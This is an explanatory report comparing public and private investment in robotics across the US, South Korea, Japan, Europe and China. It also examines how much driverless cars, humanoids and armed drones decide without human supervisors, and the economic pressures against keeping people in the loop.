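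An earlier project shows why such laboratories need human checks. In 2023 researchers at the department's Berkeley laboratory reported that their robotic system, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. It chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and used software to interpret X-ray measurements. Outside chemists who reviewed the data argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that none of the materials was new. Nobody was in danger, and other scientists could find the problem because the data were published, but military robots seldom leave a public record of this kind.

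### Is there a national robotics strategy?

At the end of 2025 the United States had no national robotics strategy like those in South Korea and Japan. The Association for Advancing Automation, which represents robot makers and their customers, had called for one that March. It wanted tax incentives, a federal robotics office and more government use of robots, and warned that China was moving ahead. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to support robots and drones as part of manufacturing, but gave them no budget of their own.

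The administration has also considered tariffs on imported robots. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether these imports threaten national security, a finding that could justify tariffs. Tariffs would help US robot makers at their customers' expense and cost the government nothing, so they would not appear in any count of public investment.

In December 2025 *Politico* reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been meeting the heads of robot companies. Such an order can change how agencies buy robots or enforce rules on them, but Congress would still have to approve any new money.

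## How much private money is there, and how do the four regions compare?

Estimates of private investment in robotics companies in 2025 range from about $14 billion to $35 billion, depending on the source and its definition of a robot. Companies in the United States received most of it. The US government spends little on civil robots, so private investors decide most of what gets built there. In South Korea and Japan the state has more influence over what gets built, though there seem to be no comparable figures for private investment in those countries.

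### Why the totals disagree

Most counts cover venture capital, the money investors pay for shares in young companies not yet on the stock market. PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, counted $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals worldwide in 2025, as Javaheri reports in *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (2026). PitchBook sorts the companies into eight segments. The largest is defence and security ($8 billion), followed by industrial robots ($5.9 billion) and consumer robots ($5.3 billion). The other five are medicine, farming, logistics, components and software. No segment covers driverless cars.

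PitchBook's competitor Crunchbase counted about half as much. Surgical robots, operating systems and factory automation took the largest sums in Crunchbase's robotics data in the first seven months of 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Robotics Startup Funding Rises* (2025). Military drones may explain part of the gap, because a tracker can list their makers as defence companies rather than robotics companies. They can't explain all of it, because PitchBook's total would still be $19.6 billion without the whole defence segment.

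*State of Robotics* (2026), by the US venture capital firm F-Prime, re-sorts PitchBook's data and gives a total of $20.4 billion for 2025. This includes driverless cars but leaves out Asia. The highest figure, about $35 billion, comes from Keay's *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (2026), a newsletter's list of funding rounds.

| Tracker | 2025 total (billion dollars) | Area | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
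| Keay | About 35 | World | Included |
| PitchBook | 27.6 | World | No segment for them |
| F-Prime | 20.4 | Americas, Europe and Israel | Included |
| Crunchbase | About 14 | World | Unclear |

The segment figures are rougher than the totals. PitchBook files Generative Bionics, an Italian maker of humanoids, under uncrewed aircraft. It also counts Hadrian, which raised $391 million to build automated factories. Hadrian uses robots to make aircraft and weapons parts, but it sells the parts rather than the robots.

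Totals also grow after publication, because companies often disclose a funding round months later. In September 2025, PitchBook's *2025年垂直快照* (2025) put the second quarter of that year at $8.8 billion in 221 deals. By March 2026, the total for the same quarter had grown to $11.9 billion in 263 deals. Comparing this year's first figure with last year's revised one therefore tends to understate growth. Some amounts are never disclosed. About a third of the rounds on Keay's list for February 2026 have no amount listed, though she expects those to be small.

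### One round of $16 billion

In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless car company mostly owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $16 billion. That is more than all robotics companies together raised in 2025, by Crunchbase's count. Any total for the first half of 2026 depends heavily on whether it includes this one deal.

Keay's lists for January and February add up to $8.7 billion without Waymo and $24.7 billion with it. Vidal and Gupta (2026), using data from S&P Global, counted $23.26 billion of private equity investment in autonomous vehicles between 1 January and 28 April, or $7.26 billion without Waymo.

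Even without Waymo, the $7.26 billion is more than twice the previous year's pace, since S&P's total for all of 2025 was $10.18 billion. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime's updated count reached $50.7 billion by the end of September 2026. Without Waymo, the count is $34.7 billion, which is still more than in any earlier full year. Faisal calls these figures global, but the totals for 2022 to 2024 match those in F-Prime's March edition, so the figures probably still leave out Asia.

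Trackers disagree on whether Waymo is a robotics company. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*, which relies on Crunchbase, calls the humanoid maker Figure the most valuable robotics company, at $39 billion. That is true only if Waymo is excluded, because its investors valued it at $126 billion. Yet the article includes Nuro, which also develops driverless vehicles. Crunchbase may leave Waymo out because it is a subsidiary of Alphabet.

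Figures for "autonomous vehicles" are no more reliable. F-Prime counted only $0.9 billion of investment in the category for 2025, less than a tenth of S&P's figure. S&P covers the whole world and includes suppliers of parts and software, as well as Saronic, which builds uncrewed ships for the US Navy.

### Where the American money went

A few companies get most of the money. F-Prime counted 29 rounds of more than $150 million in 2025, and together they raised $13.5 billion, about two-thirds of the total.

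**Driverless cars.** Waymo had already raised $5.6 billion in 2024. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles with no driver. The new money was to pay for expansion to more than 20 further cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London. Waymo is unusual among these companies because its investors are mainly paying to expand an existing service. US companies in S&P's category received $18.27 billion by late April, and all but about $0.5 billion of that went to Waymo and Saronic.

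Figure, which makes humanoid robots, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, according to PitchBook's *Robotics*. Its $39 billion valuation is what all its shares would be worth at the price the latest investors paid, not the amount the company has received. According to Nayler and Vickery's *Robots* (2026), Figure had shipped about 150 robots at the time, whereas Fanuc has yearly revenue of about $5.5 billion. In a trial at a BMW factory, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour.

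Apptronik, a Texas company that makes the humanoid robot Apollo, raised $415 million in February 2025 and about $520 million a year later, at a valuation of more than $5.5 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion*, 2026). Its partners include Mercedes-Benz, the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Jabil, and it is working with Google DeepMind on the robot's AI, according to *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A*. Google and Mercedes-Benz are also investors, so some of the companies funding the robot expect to supply technology for it or use it.

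Tesla pays for its humanoid, Optimus, out of its own budget, so none of that spending appears in the venture capital totals. F-Prime reports that Tesla is converting car production lines in California to make Optimus and is aiming for a million robots a year. In January 2026 Tesla expected to invest more than $20 billion that year, but that sum also covered cars, batteries and computing, and the company gave no separate figure for Optimus. Tesla may well be spending more on humanoids than Figure and Apptronik together, but nobody outside the company can check this.

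**Robot foundation models.** The $1.4 billion round led by SoftBank brought Skild AI's total funding to $2.2 billion and valued the company at over $14 billion, according to NeuronFeed's *Best AI Robotics Tools* (2026). Physical Intelligence, which developed the shirt-folding model π0.7, raised $600 million in November 2025 in a round led by CapitalG, one of Alphabet's investment funds. It raised another $1 billion in 2026, Faisal reports. Investment in humanoids and robot foundation models, which F-Prime counts together, rose from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $6.1 billion in 2025.

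**Weapons and ships.** Anduril makes drones, uncrewed submarines, an uncrewed fighter jet and software to coordinate them. It raised $2.5 billion in 2025, 40% of the $6.3 billion that F-Prime counted for defence robotics that year. The 2025 total was more than six times the total for 2023. Saronic, which raised $1.75 billion in early 2026, builds boats that can sail without a crew, from small fast ones to ships that can carry cargo or weapons. Shield AI, which makes surveillance drones and software that flies aircraft without a pilot, raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, according to ION Analytics (2026).

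These three companies depend on military orders, so their private investors are betting partly on future public spending. The investors may lose money if Congress provides much less for DAWG than the Pentagon requested, which gives them a reason to lobby for the budget.

Robots still get a small part of the money going into AI. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. That is nearly eight times the total PitchBook counted for all robotics start-ups worldwide in 2025.

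### Converting the sums to one basis

Governments announce spending over periods that range from one year to fifteen, so their totals are comparable only after conversion to yearly amounts. Japan's 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI covers fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2040, which is 15 fiscal years:

10.5 trillion yen / 15 years = 0.7 trillion yen a year

0.7 trillion yen / 163 yen per dollar = $4.3 billion a year

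Japan's plan works out to $4.3 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $54.6 billion DAWG request for a single fiscal year. The plan looks larger only when its full $64 billion is compared with that one-year request.

That comparison isn't quite fair either, because DAWG could have taken up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion it hoped to get through reconciliation. Spread evenly, this would be about $10.7 billion a year, or $11.7 billion with the $1 billion from the ordinary budget. Japan's yearly sum is more than a third of that total, but it includes private money, while all of DAWG's would come from taxpayers.

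An average also doesn't show how spending varies from year to year. The Japanese government has committed 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which is 55% of the annual average, and nobody knows whether spending will rise or fall after that.

The table uses 1,400 won and 163 yen to the dollar, and assumes $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound. For sums that cover several years, it gives the yearly average. Some rows overlap, so adding them up would give the wrong total.

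| Region | Money | Billion dollars a year | Public or private | Civil or military | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Physical AI budget, 2026 | 0.6 | Public | Mostly civil | Committed |
| South Korea | Physical AI in the budget bill for 2027 | 2.2 | Public | Mostly civil | Requested, before parliament's changes |
| Japan | Noetra's AI model, fiscal 2026 | 2.4 | Public | Civil | Committed |
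| Japan | Physical AI, fiscal 2026–2040 | 4.3 | Both | Mostly civil | Forecast |
| Japan | Uncrewed military systems, fiscal 2026 | 1.9 | Public | Military | Requested |
| Europe | Horizon Europe's robotics topics, 2026–2027 | 0.035 | Public | Civil | Budgeted |
| Europe | French drones, 2024–2030 | 0.8 | Public | Military | Planned |
| Europe | British autonomous systems, over a five-year parliament | At least 1.1 | Public | Military | Planned |
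| Europe | Venture capital, 2025 | 3.9 | Mostly private | Both | Invested |
| United States | Federal robotics research, early 2020s | A few tenths | Public | Mostly civil | Spent |
| United States | DAWG, fiscal 2026 | 0.2 | Public | Military | Committed |
| United States | DAWG, fiscal 2027 | 54.6 | Public | Military | Requested, mostly with little prospect |
| Americas | Venture capital, 2025 | 16.3 | Mostly private | Both | Invested |

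These figures leave out Germany's 10 billion euros for drones because the government gave no end date, so the yearly amount can't be calculated. They also leave out Hyundai's 125.2 trillion won because no one outside the company knows how much of it is for robots.

### What the table can and cannot show

The comparison between American and European venture capital is the most reliable, because both figures come from F-Prime and cover the same year. Companies in the Americas raised about four times as much as those in Europe. The gap may be changing, since PitchBook reported in October 2026 that European robotics and drone companies had already raised more than twice their 2025 total.

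Mixing figures from different trackers could easily distort this comparison. European Business Magazine reports 1.45 billion euros for European robotics start-ups in 2025, or about $1.7 billion, which is less than half of F-Prime's European figure of $3.9 billion. Comparing the lower figure with F-Prime's American total would make American investment look almost ten times as large as European investment, instead of four times.

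Comparing committed sums with requests causes larger errors. In fiscal 2026 DAWG had less money than South Korea's physical AI programmes, but its request for 2027 was far larger than theirs. Neither comparison is a good guide to the two countries as a whole, because other US military offices also buy robots and South Korea's figure covers many ministries.

There is no good way to rank South Korea and Japan by private investment. F-Prime leaves them out, and a figure for their start-ups would miss most of what their companies invest. Trackers assign money to the country of the company that receives it, so SoftBank's share of the Skild AI round counts as investment in an American company. SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robot business isn't venture capital, and Hyundai's spending on Boston Dynamics is also missing from the totals. Korean and Japanese companies could be investing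 very large sums even if venture capital in Seoul or Tokyo were low.

"Private" is also a loose term, because some of the money comes from governments. Waymo's investors include Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, and Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi state fund. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Apptronik. Adding the public and private totals for Europe would count the European Investment Bank's money for Neura twice.

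### A check against the federation's review

The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, reviews state research programmes around the world. Its review with data up to 2024 is useful for checking orders of magnitude.

The check works fairly well for the United States. The review gives $10.3 billion for autonomy and robotics in the Defense Department's 2023 budget and about $70 million requested for the National Science Foundation's robotics research in 2024. The defense figure is consistent with the $13.4 billion that the department requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. It is almost 150 times the foundation's figure, which supports the impression that US public money for robots is overwhelmingly military.

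The EU figures are harder to reconcile. The review lists 174 million euros for robotics-related work from 2023 to 2025, or 58 million a year, while Horizon Europe's robotics topics for 2026 and 2027 come to about 30 million a year. It seems more likely that the federation counted broader topics that also involve robots than that the EU cut its robotics budget by almost half, since the review mentions clean energy and health alongside robotics.

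For South Korea, the review gives 180 billion won for a plan that runs until 2028. Over five years that is 36 billion won a year, whereas the government's robot-related budget was 200 billion won in 2025 alone. The federation evidently counted one plan rather than all state spending. Part of the jump to 3.1 trillion won therefore comes from a change in what people count, though the year-on-year increase from 0.9 trillion is still large.

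One of the Japanese figures must be wrong. The review converts 25 billion yen for the Moonshot programme into $440 million, which would require an exchange rate of 57 yen to the dollar, stronger than the yen has ever been. At 163 yen to the dollar, 25 billion yen is about $153 million.

### China for scale

China's share of humanoid investment depends on which rounds one includes. Three of the ten largest early-stage robotics deals that Javaheri lists for the last quarter of 2025 went to makers of humanoids. Galbot and Robotera, both Chinese, raised $440.5 million between them, and Generative Bionics raised $81.1 million, so China's share of the three deals was 84%. Including the $1 billion that Figure raised in September lowers that share to about 29%. These are too few deals for a national estimate, and a better one is difficult to make because PitchBook classifies Galbot under industrial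 robots and Robotera under consumer robots.

F-Prime's 2025 total for the Americas, Europe and Israel, excluding driverless cars, is $19.5 billion, and PitchBook's world total is $27.6 billion. If the two totals otherwise count the same companies, about $8 billion, or 29% of the world total, went to companies elsewhere. That 29% is a rough upper limit on China's share of venture capital for all robots. China's actual share would be somewhat lower, because the $8 billion also includes South Korea, Japan and India.

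Chinese companies often raise smaller sums or use the stock market. Vidal and Gupta counted 18 autonomous vehicle deals in China in the first four months of 2026, a third of the world total and more than in any other country, but the largest was worth only $500 million. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTech has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2023, and the money it raises there is not venture capital. American companies are starting to go public too. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* reports that Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, agreed in 2026 to a merger that would take it public at a value of $2.5 billion.

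The amount of state money is the largest unknown. In March 2025 China's planning agency announced a venture fund that it expects to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years from local governments and private investors. That averages about $7 billion a year, but it covers all advanced technology, not just robots. The federation's review lists just $45 million for China's special programme on intelligent robots. This is less than the US National Science Foundation requested for one year, but it does not show that China spends less overall. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) expected humanoid companies worldwide to raise a record $10 billion in 2026, and Chinese makers with state backing compete for the same customers.

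### Who can attach conditions to the money?

Companies in the Americas raised $16.3 billion privately in 2025. The US government's civil research budget is tiny by comparison, so the government has less opportunity than South Korea's or Japan's to attach safety conditions to its funding for civil robots.

Some private money pays for supervision directly. Exein, a company in Rome that protects robots and other connected machines from hackers, raised $270 million in September 2026. FORT Robotics, which makes wireless emergency stops, had arranged about $31 million alongside its planned stock market listing and announced another $20 million in October. These sums total about $320 million, or a fiftieth of Waymo's round.

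## How much do these robots decide without a person today?

Waymo's cars make nearly all their driving decisions themselves, while most armed drones still attack targets that a person has chosen. Humanoids are harder to judge because their makers publish how many parts a robot moved but seldom how often someone had to help it. Buyers and investors want machines that need fewer people, so how often people still step in is a good measure of what the money has bought, but few companies disclose it.

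### Who helps a driverless car?

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their driverless vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can tell a lorry how to handle an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody answers, the lorry should pull over by itself.

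Waymo's system is similar. When a car's software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and the first suitable agent answers. The agent might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's reply to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

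Some companies give their remote staff more control than others:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Delay in one direction (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the car's own proposals | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Zoox | Give advice, such as a path to follow | At worst 333 |
| Waymo | Give advice, and move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (so far only in training) | 150 from the United States, 250 from the Philippines |
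| Tesla | Give advice, and drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |

Delay matters most when a person is steering. A lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, according to research cited in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla's speed limit reduces this risk, since a car at 10 mph moves only about 1.3 metres in that time.

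All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. His office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. For Waymo, however, public figures set an upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provide over 400,000 rides and drive more than four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so the most help an average ride could get is:

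70 agents × 168 hours × 60 minutes / 400,000 rides = 1.8 minutes a ride

The cars drive about 10 miles per ride, including the empty stretches between passengers. Even if every agent is busy day and night, people can't be driving these cars remotely most of the time. But 1.8 minutes per ride could still be enough for an agent to decide what the car does at the hardest moment of every ride, so the number of requests would be worth knowing.

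Waymo also treats its ratio of vehicles to agents as confidential, but its own figures work out to about 43 vehicles per agent. The actual number at any moment is lower because some cars are parked or charging. According to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 by October. If Waymo hadn't added agents, each would have had about 60 vehicles. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

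### Do driverless cars crash less?

A car that needs little human help can still drive badly, so its crash record must be assessed separately. The best independent evidence on crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

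Companies have to report minor crashes that most drivers would never report to the police. To make the comparison with human drivers fair, the researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

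Waymo's own comparison with human drivers is more recent and covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (about 3 instead of about 58). Waymo takes the human figures from police records, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. These adjustments could favour Waymo, but the independent researchers used a different method and found almost the same reduction in injury crashes.

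These results cover only one company, and they measure its cars and remote agents together. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that happen, which doesn't require mileage, so it includes every company that files reports. But it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

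### Eleven months in a car factory

The humanoid maker Figure has published more about its work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, than most of its competitors have about theirs. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 robots took part in an 11-month pilot there. They picked sheet-metal parts from racks and put them on a fixture, and a conventional robot arm then welded them.

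Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets for the robot. It had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It had to place all three parts correctly, to within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles. It also had to work through each shift without needing a person to pause or reset it.

Figure did not publish how often people stepped in or how accurate the robots were. Based on its totals, the robots handled roughly 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds, which is much slower than the target. They may have been too slow or spent a lot of time waiting for the rest of the line.

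At that pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that was right 99% of the time would make two or three mistakes. To reach zero interventions, it would have to notice and correct them itself. Amazon's stowing robot is better documented, because its developers published how often a person had to fix something.

The BMW robots also decided little. They worked out where to step and how to grip, but people had already chosen which parts to fetch and where to put them. BMW plans to continue with the newer Figure 03 in logistics, where it would put parts in the right order for assembly.

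### Demonstrations and unfamiliar tasks

Public demonstrations are weaker evidence, because a person may be controlling the robot from another room. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that employees had controlled some of the robots' actions. A year later Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every chore she saw, including putting three items in a dishwasher, which took five minutes.

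Remote control is useful because the operator's movements become training data. 1X also told customers that its staff could take over chores the robot had not learned. But a video of a remotely controlled robot mainly shows that the hardware works. An investor who mistakes it for a demonstration of autonomy will overestimate how soon the company can do without the operator.

Robot foundation models are reducing the need for such help but have not yet eliminated it. Ai and colleagues' 2026 model, π0.7, succeeded on 60–80% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks. If a household gave its robot five unfamiliar chores and each outcome were independent of the others, the chance of the robot completing all five would be 33% at an 80% success rate (0.8⁵) and 8% at a 60% rate. Such a robot can save its owner work, but somebody has to check on it.

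### What drones do after losing the radio link

Armed drones most often act alone in the last part of an attack, using what engineers call terminal guidance. The operator watches the drone's video and marks a target, such as a truck. The drone's software stores what the truck looks like, finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link, the drone continues to the truck. Because the operator selected that truck, the Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous.

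The operator still loses the ability to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and a bus could pull up beside the truck in that time.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an August article about a *New York Times* investigation, reported that terminal guidance was so far the only large-scale use of machine vision in drone attacks. The Hornet drone, which appears able to select its own targets, may already be an exception. Both Russia and Ukraine are testing drones that choose what to hit. According to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine has tested such systems in Crimea without any reported deaths.

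### Have autonomous weapons killed people?

Matthew Sparkes, a reporter for *New Scientist*, heard Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim about the ten Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and made it public on 10 June 2026. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. After the attack, people flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

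Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. It also says Kokhanovskyy "confirmed" the killings, which is too strong, because the only public evidence for them is his own account. He develops drones, so he benefits if people believe they work. Nobody watched the attack as it happened, and soldiers near Bakhmut could have died from many other weapons. The claim is still plausible, since the technology exists.

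There is better evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer reported the findings of Ukrainian investigators in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza lists the main ones. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included this drone sent no radio signals. This drone contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the stored pictures of the terrain and the kinds of target that the software could recognise.

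Operators had apparently sent the drone to that petrol station to find a propane tank by itself. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, without reaching a tank. The software seems to have chosen a target, but not the people the drone killed. All the investigators were Ukrainian. The *New York Times* published no pictures of this drone's wreckage, though its reporters photographed the computers in two others.

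The evidence is weaker for an earlier case than for either of these. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were in that mode when they attacked, or that they killed anyone.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that when jamming cuts off a drone, no one can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Small Wars Journal also warns that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video. But investigators in the Zaporizhzhia case learned a lot from an intact computer, so verification is sometimes possible. They could do this only because Russia had left the computer unencrypted and some of the drones had failed to explode. An army that wants to hide what its drones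 are doing can easily encrypt their computers.

### Why a supervisor may not be enough

Supervisors can be overwhelmed when many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them asked remote agents for confirmation first. According to Waymo, the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. A ratio of 43 vehicles to one agent may work well on an ordinary day because the cars rarely need help at the same time, but an emergency can affect all of them at once.

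Even with plenty of time, the person can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence or had received outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so distance is an unlikely cause. The case also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will reject bad advice, because the software had correctly stopped the car before the agent's answer set it moving again.

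Military supervisors often have much less time. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The crew could have overruled it, but a British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Although they were formally in charge of the weapon, they had little chance to find out that the software was wrong.

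People also get used to trusting a machine that is usually right. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to events shown on its gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to these events. All the students knew that the gauges were always correct, and those with the aid knew that the aid was not. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it did not report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

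In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested a task closer to approving a drone strike. The 558 participants saw a quick series of pictures with symbols that marked people as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

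These were volunteers in simulations, and trained soldiers might do better. But the volunteers had an advantage over many operators because they made up their own minds before they heard the machine's opinion. An operator who sees the software's proposed target first has no earlier judgement to defend. In September 2026, witnesses in the US Congress raised a related concern, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

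Removing the person would not solve this problem. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised fire. It hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the final decision because he doubts that AI can judge people's intentions in close combat. Such software would give supervisors a reason to check again, while a system that only asks them to approve its own recommendation encourages them to agree.

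## Why is it hard for companies and armed forces to slow down?

Companies save money when each person supervises more robots, and investors have already paid for fleets that do not exist yet. Armed forces want weapons that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Both fear that a rival, most often China, will get ahead if they wait. Companies do sometimes stop despite these pressures. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, and most analysts approved.

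### Too few workers

Hong quotes Sho Yamanaka of Salesforce Ventures, an investment firm, as saying that Japanese companies' motive for buying robots "has shifted from simple efficiency to industrial survival". His firm gains if robots sell well, but independent population figures are consistent with his claim. Japan's population fell for 14 years in a row up to 2024, and only 59.6% of its people are of working age. In a 2024 Reuters/Nikkei survey, Japanese companies named labour shortages as their main reason for rushing to adopt AI.

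Companies lose more by waiting when they are short of workers. A company that wants a robot only to save on wages can keep its workers for another year while engineers improve the machine, but a company that can't fill the job loses the work. It may also struggle to find people to watch the robots, unless they can work from another country, as some of Waymo's remote agents do in the Philippines.

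### What does a supervisor cost?

Suppose a robot costs $10 an hour to own and run, and an operator costs $30 an hour. If one operator looks after N robots, the total cost per robot is 10 + 30/N dollars an hour.

| Robots per operator | Operator's cost per robot | Total cost per robot | Attention available per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 an hour | $40.00 an hour | 60 minutes an hour |
| 5 | $6.00 | $16.00 | 12 minutes |
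| 20 | $1.50 | $11.50 | 3 minutes |
| No operator | $0 | $10.00 | None |

Going from one robot per operator to five saves $24 an hour on each robot. Going from five to twenty saves another $4.50, and removing the operator altogether saves $1.50 more. A company therefore has a strong reason to give up one-to-one supervision and a much weaker one to remove the last supervisor. A law that required one operator for every 20 robots would raise costs by 15% compared with having no operators. Requiring one operator for every three robots, as Chinese regulators long did for driverless cars, would double costs.

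Waymo will soon have to decide how many agents to pay to supervise its cars. It plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report summarised in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At its earlier ratio of 43 cars per agent, Waymo would need about 465 agents on duty instead of 70. If it hired nobody, each agent would be responsible for 286 cars. Waymo can afford to keep the earlier ratio, since the extra 395 agents, at $30 an hour, would cost about $104 million a year, less than 1% of the $16 billion it raised in February 2026.

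Waymo has other costs to cut first. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but that its cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

### Investors expect much larger fleets

When investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, it had about 3,000 cars, or $42 million per car. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, had shipped about 150 of them when investors valued it at $39 billion, or $260 million per robot. These investors were paying for robots the companies have yet to build. If a company stays at its present size, its shares lose value and it will find it harder to raise money again.

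Debt adds to the pressure, because lenders expect interest even in a bad year. Stumpf reports that Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September 2026 to pay for expansion. Waymo was already operating in 14 cities that month, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

But a company can grow quickly and still do it in stages. In early September, Waymo was gradually admitting people in San Diego and Tampa who had signed up for rides. Six weeks later, it opened the service to anyone in those cities, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

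A larger fleet also collects more data. Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about four million miles a week, so they would meet a road hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. A competitor with 100 similar cars would wait about a year and a half. Simulations help, but engineers have to know about a hazard before they can simulate it.

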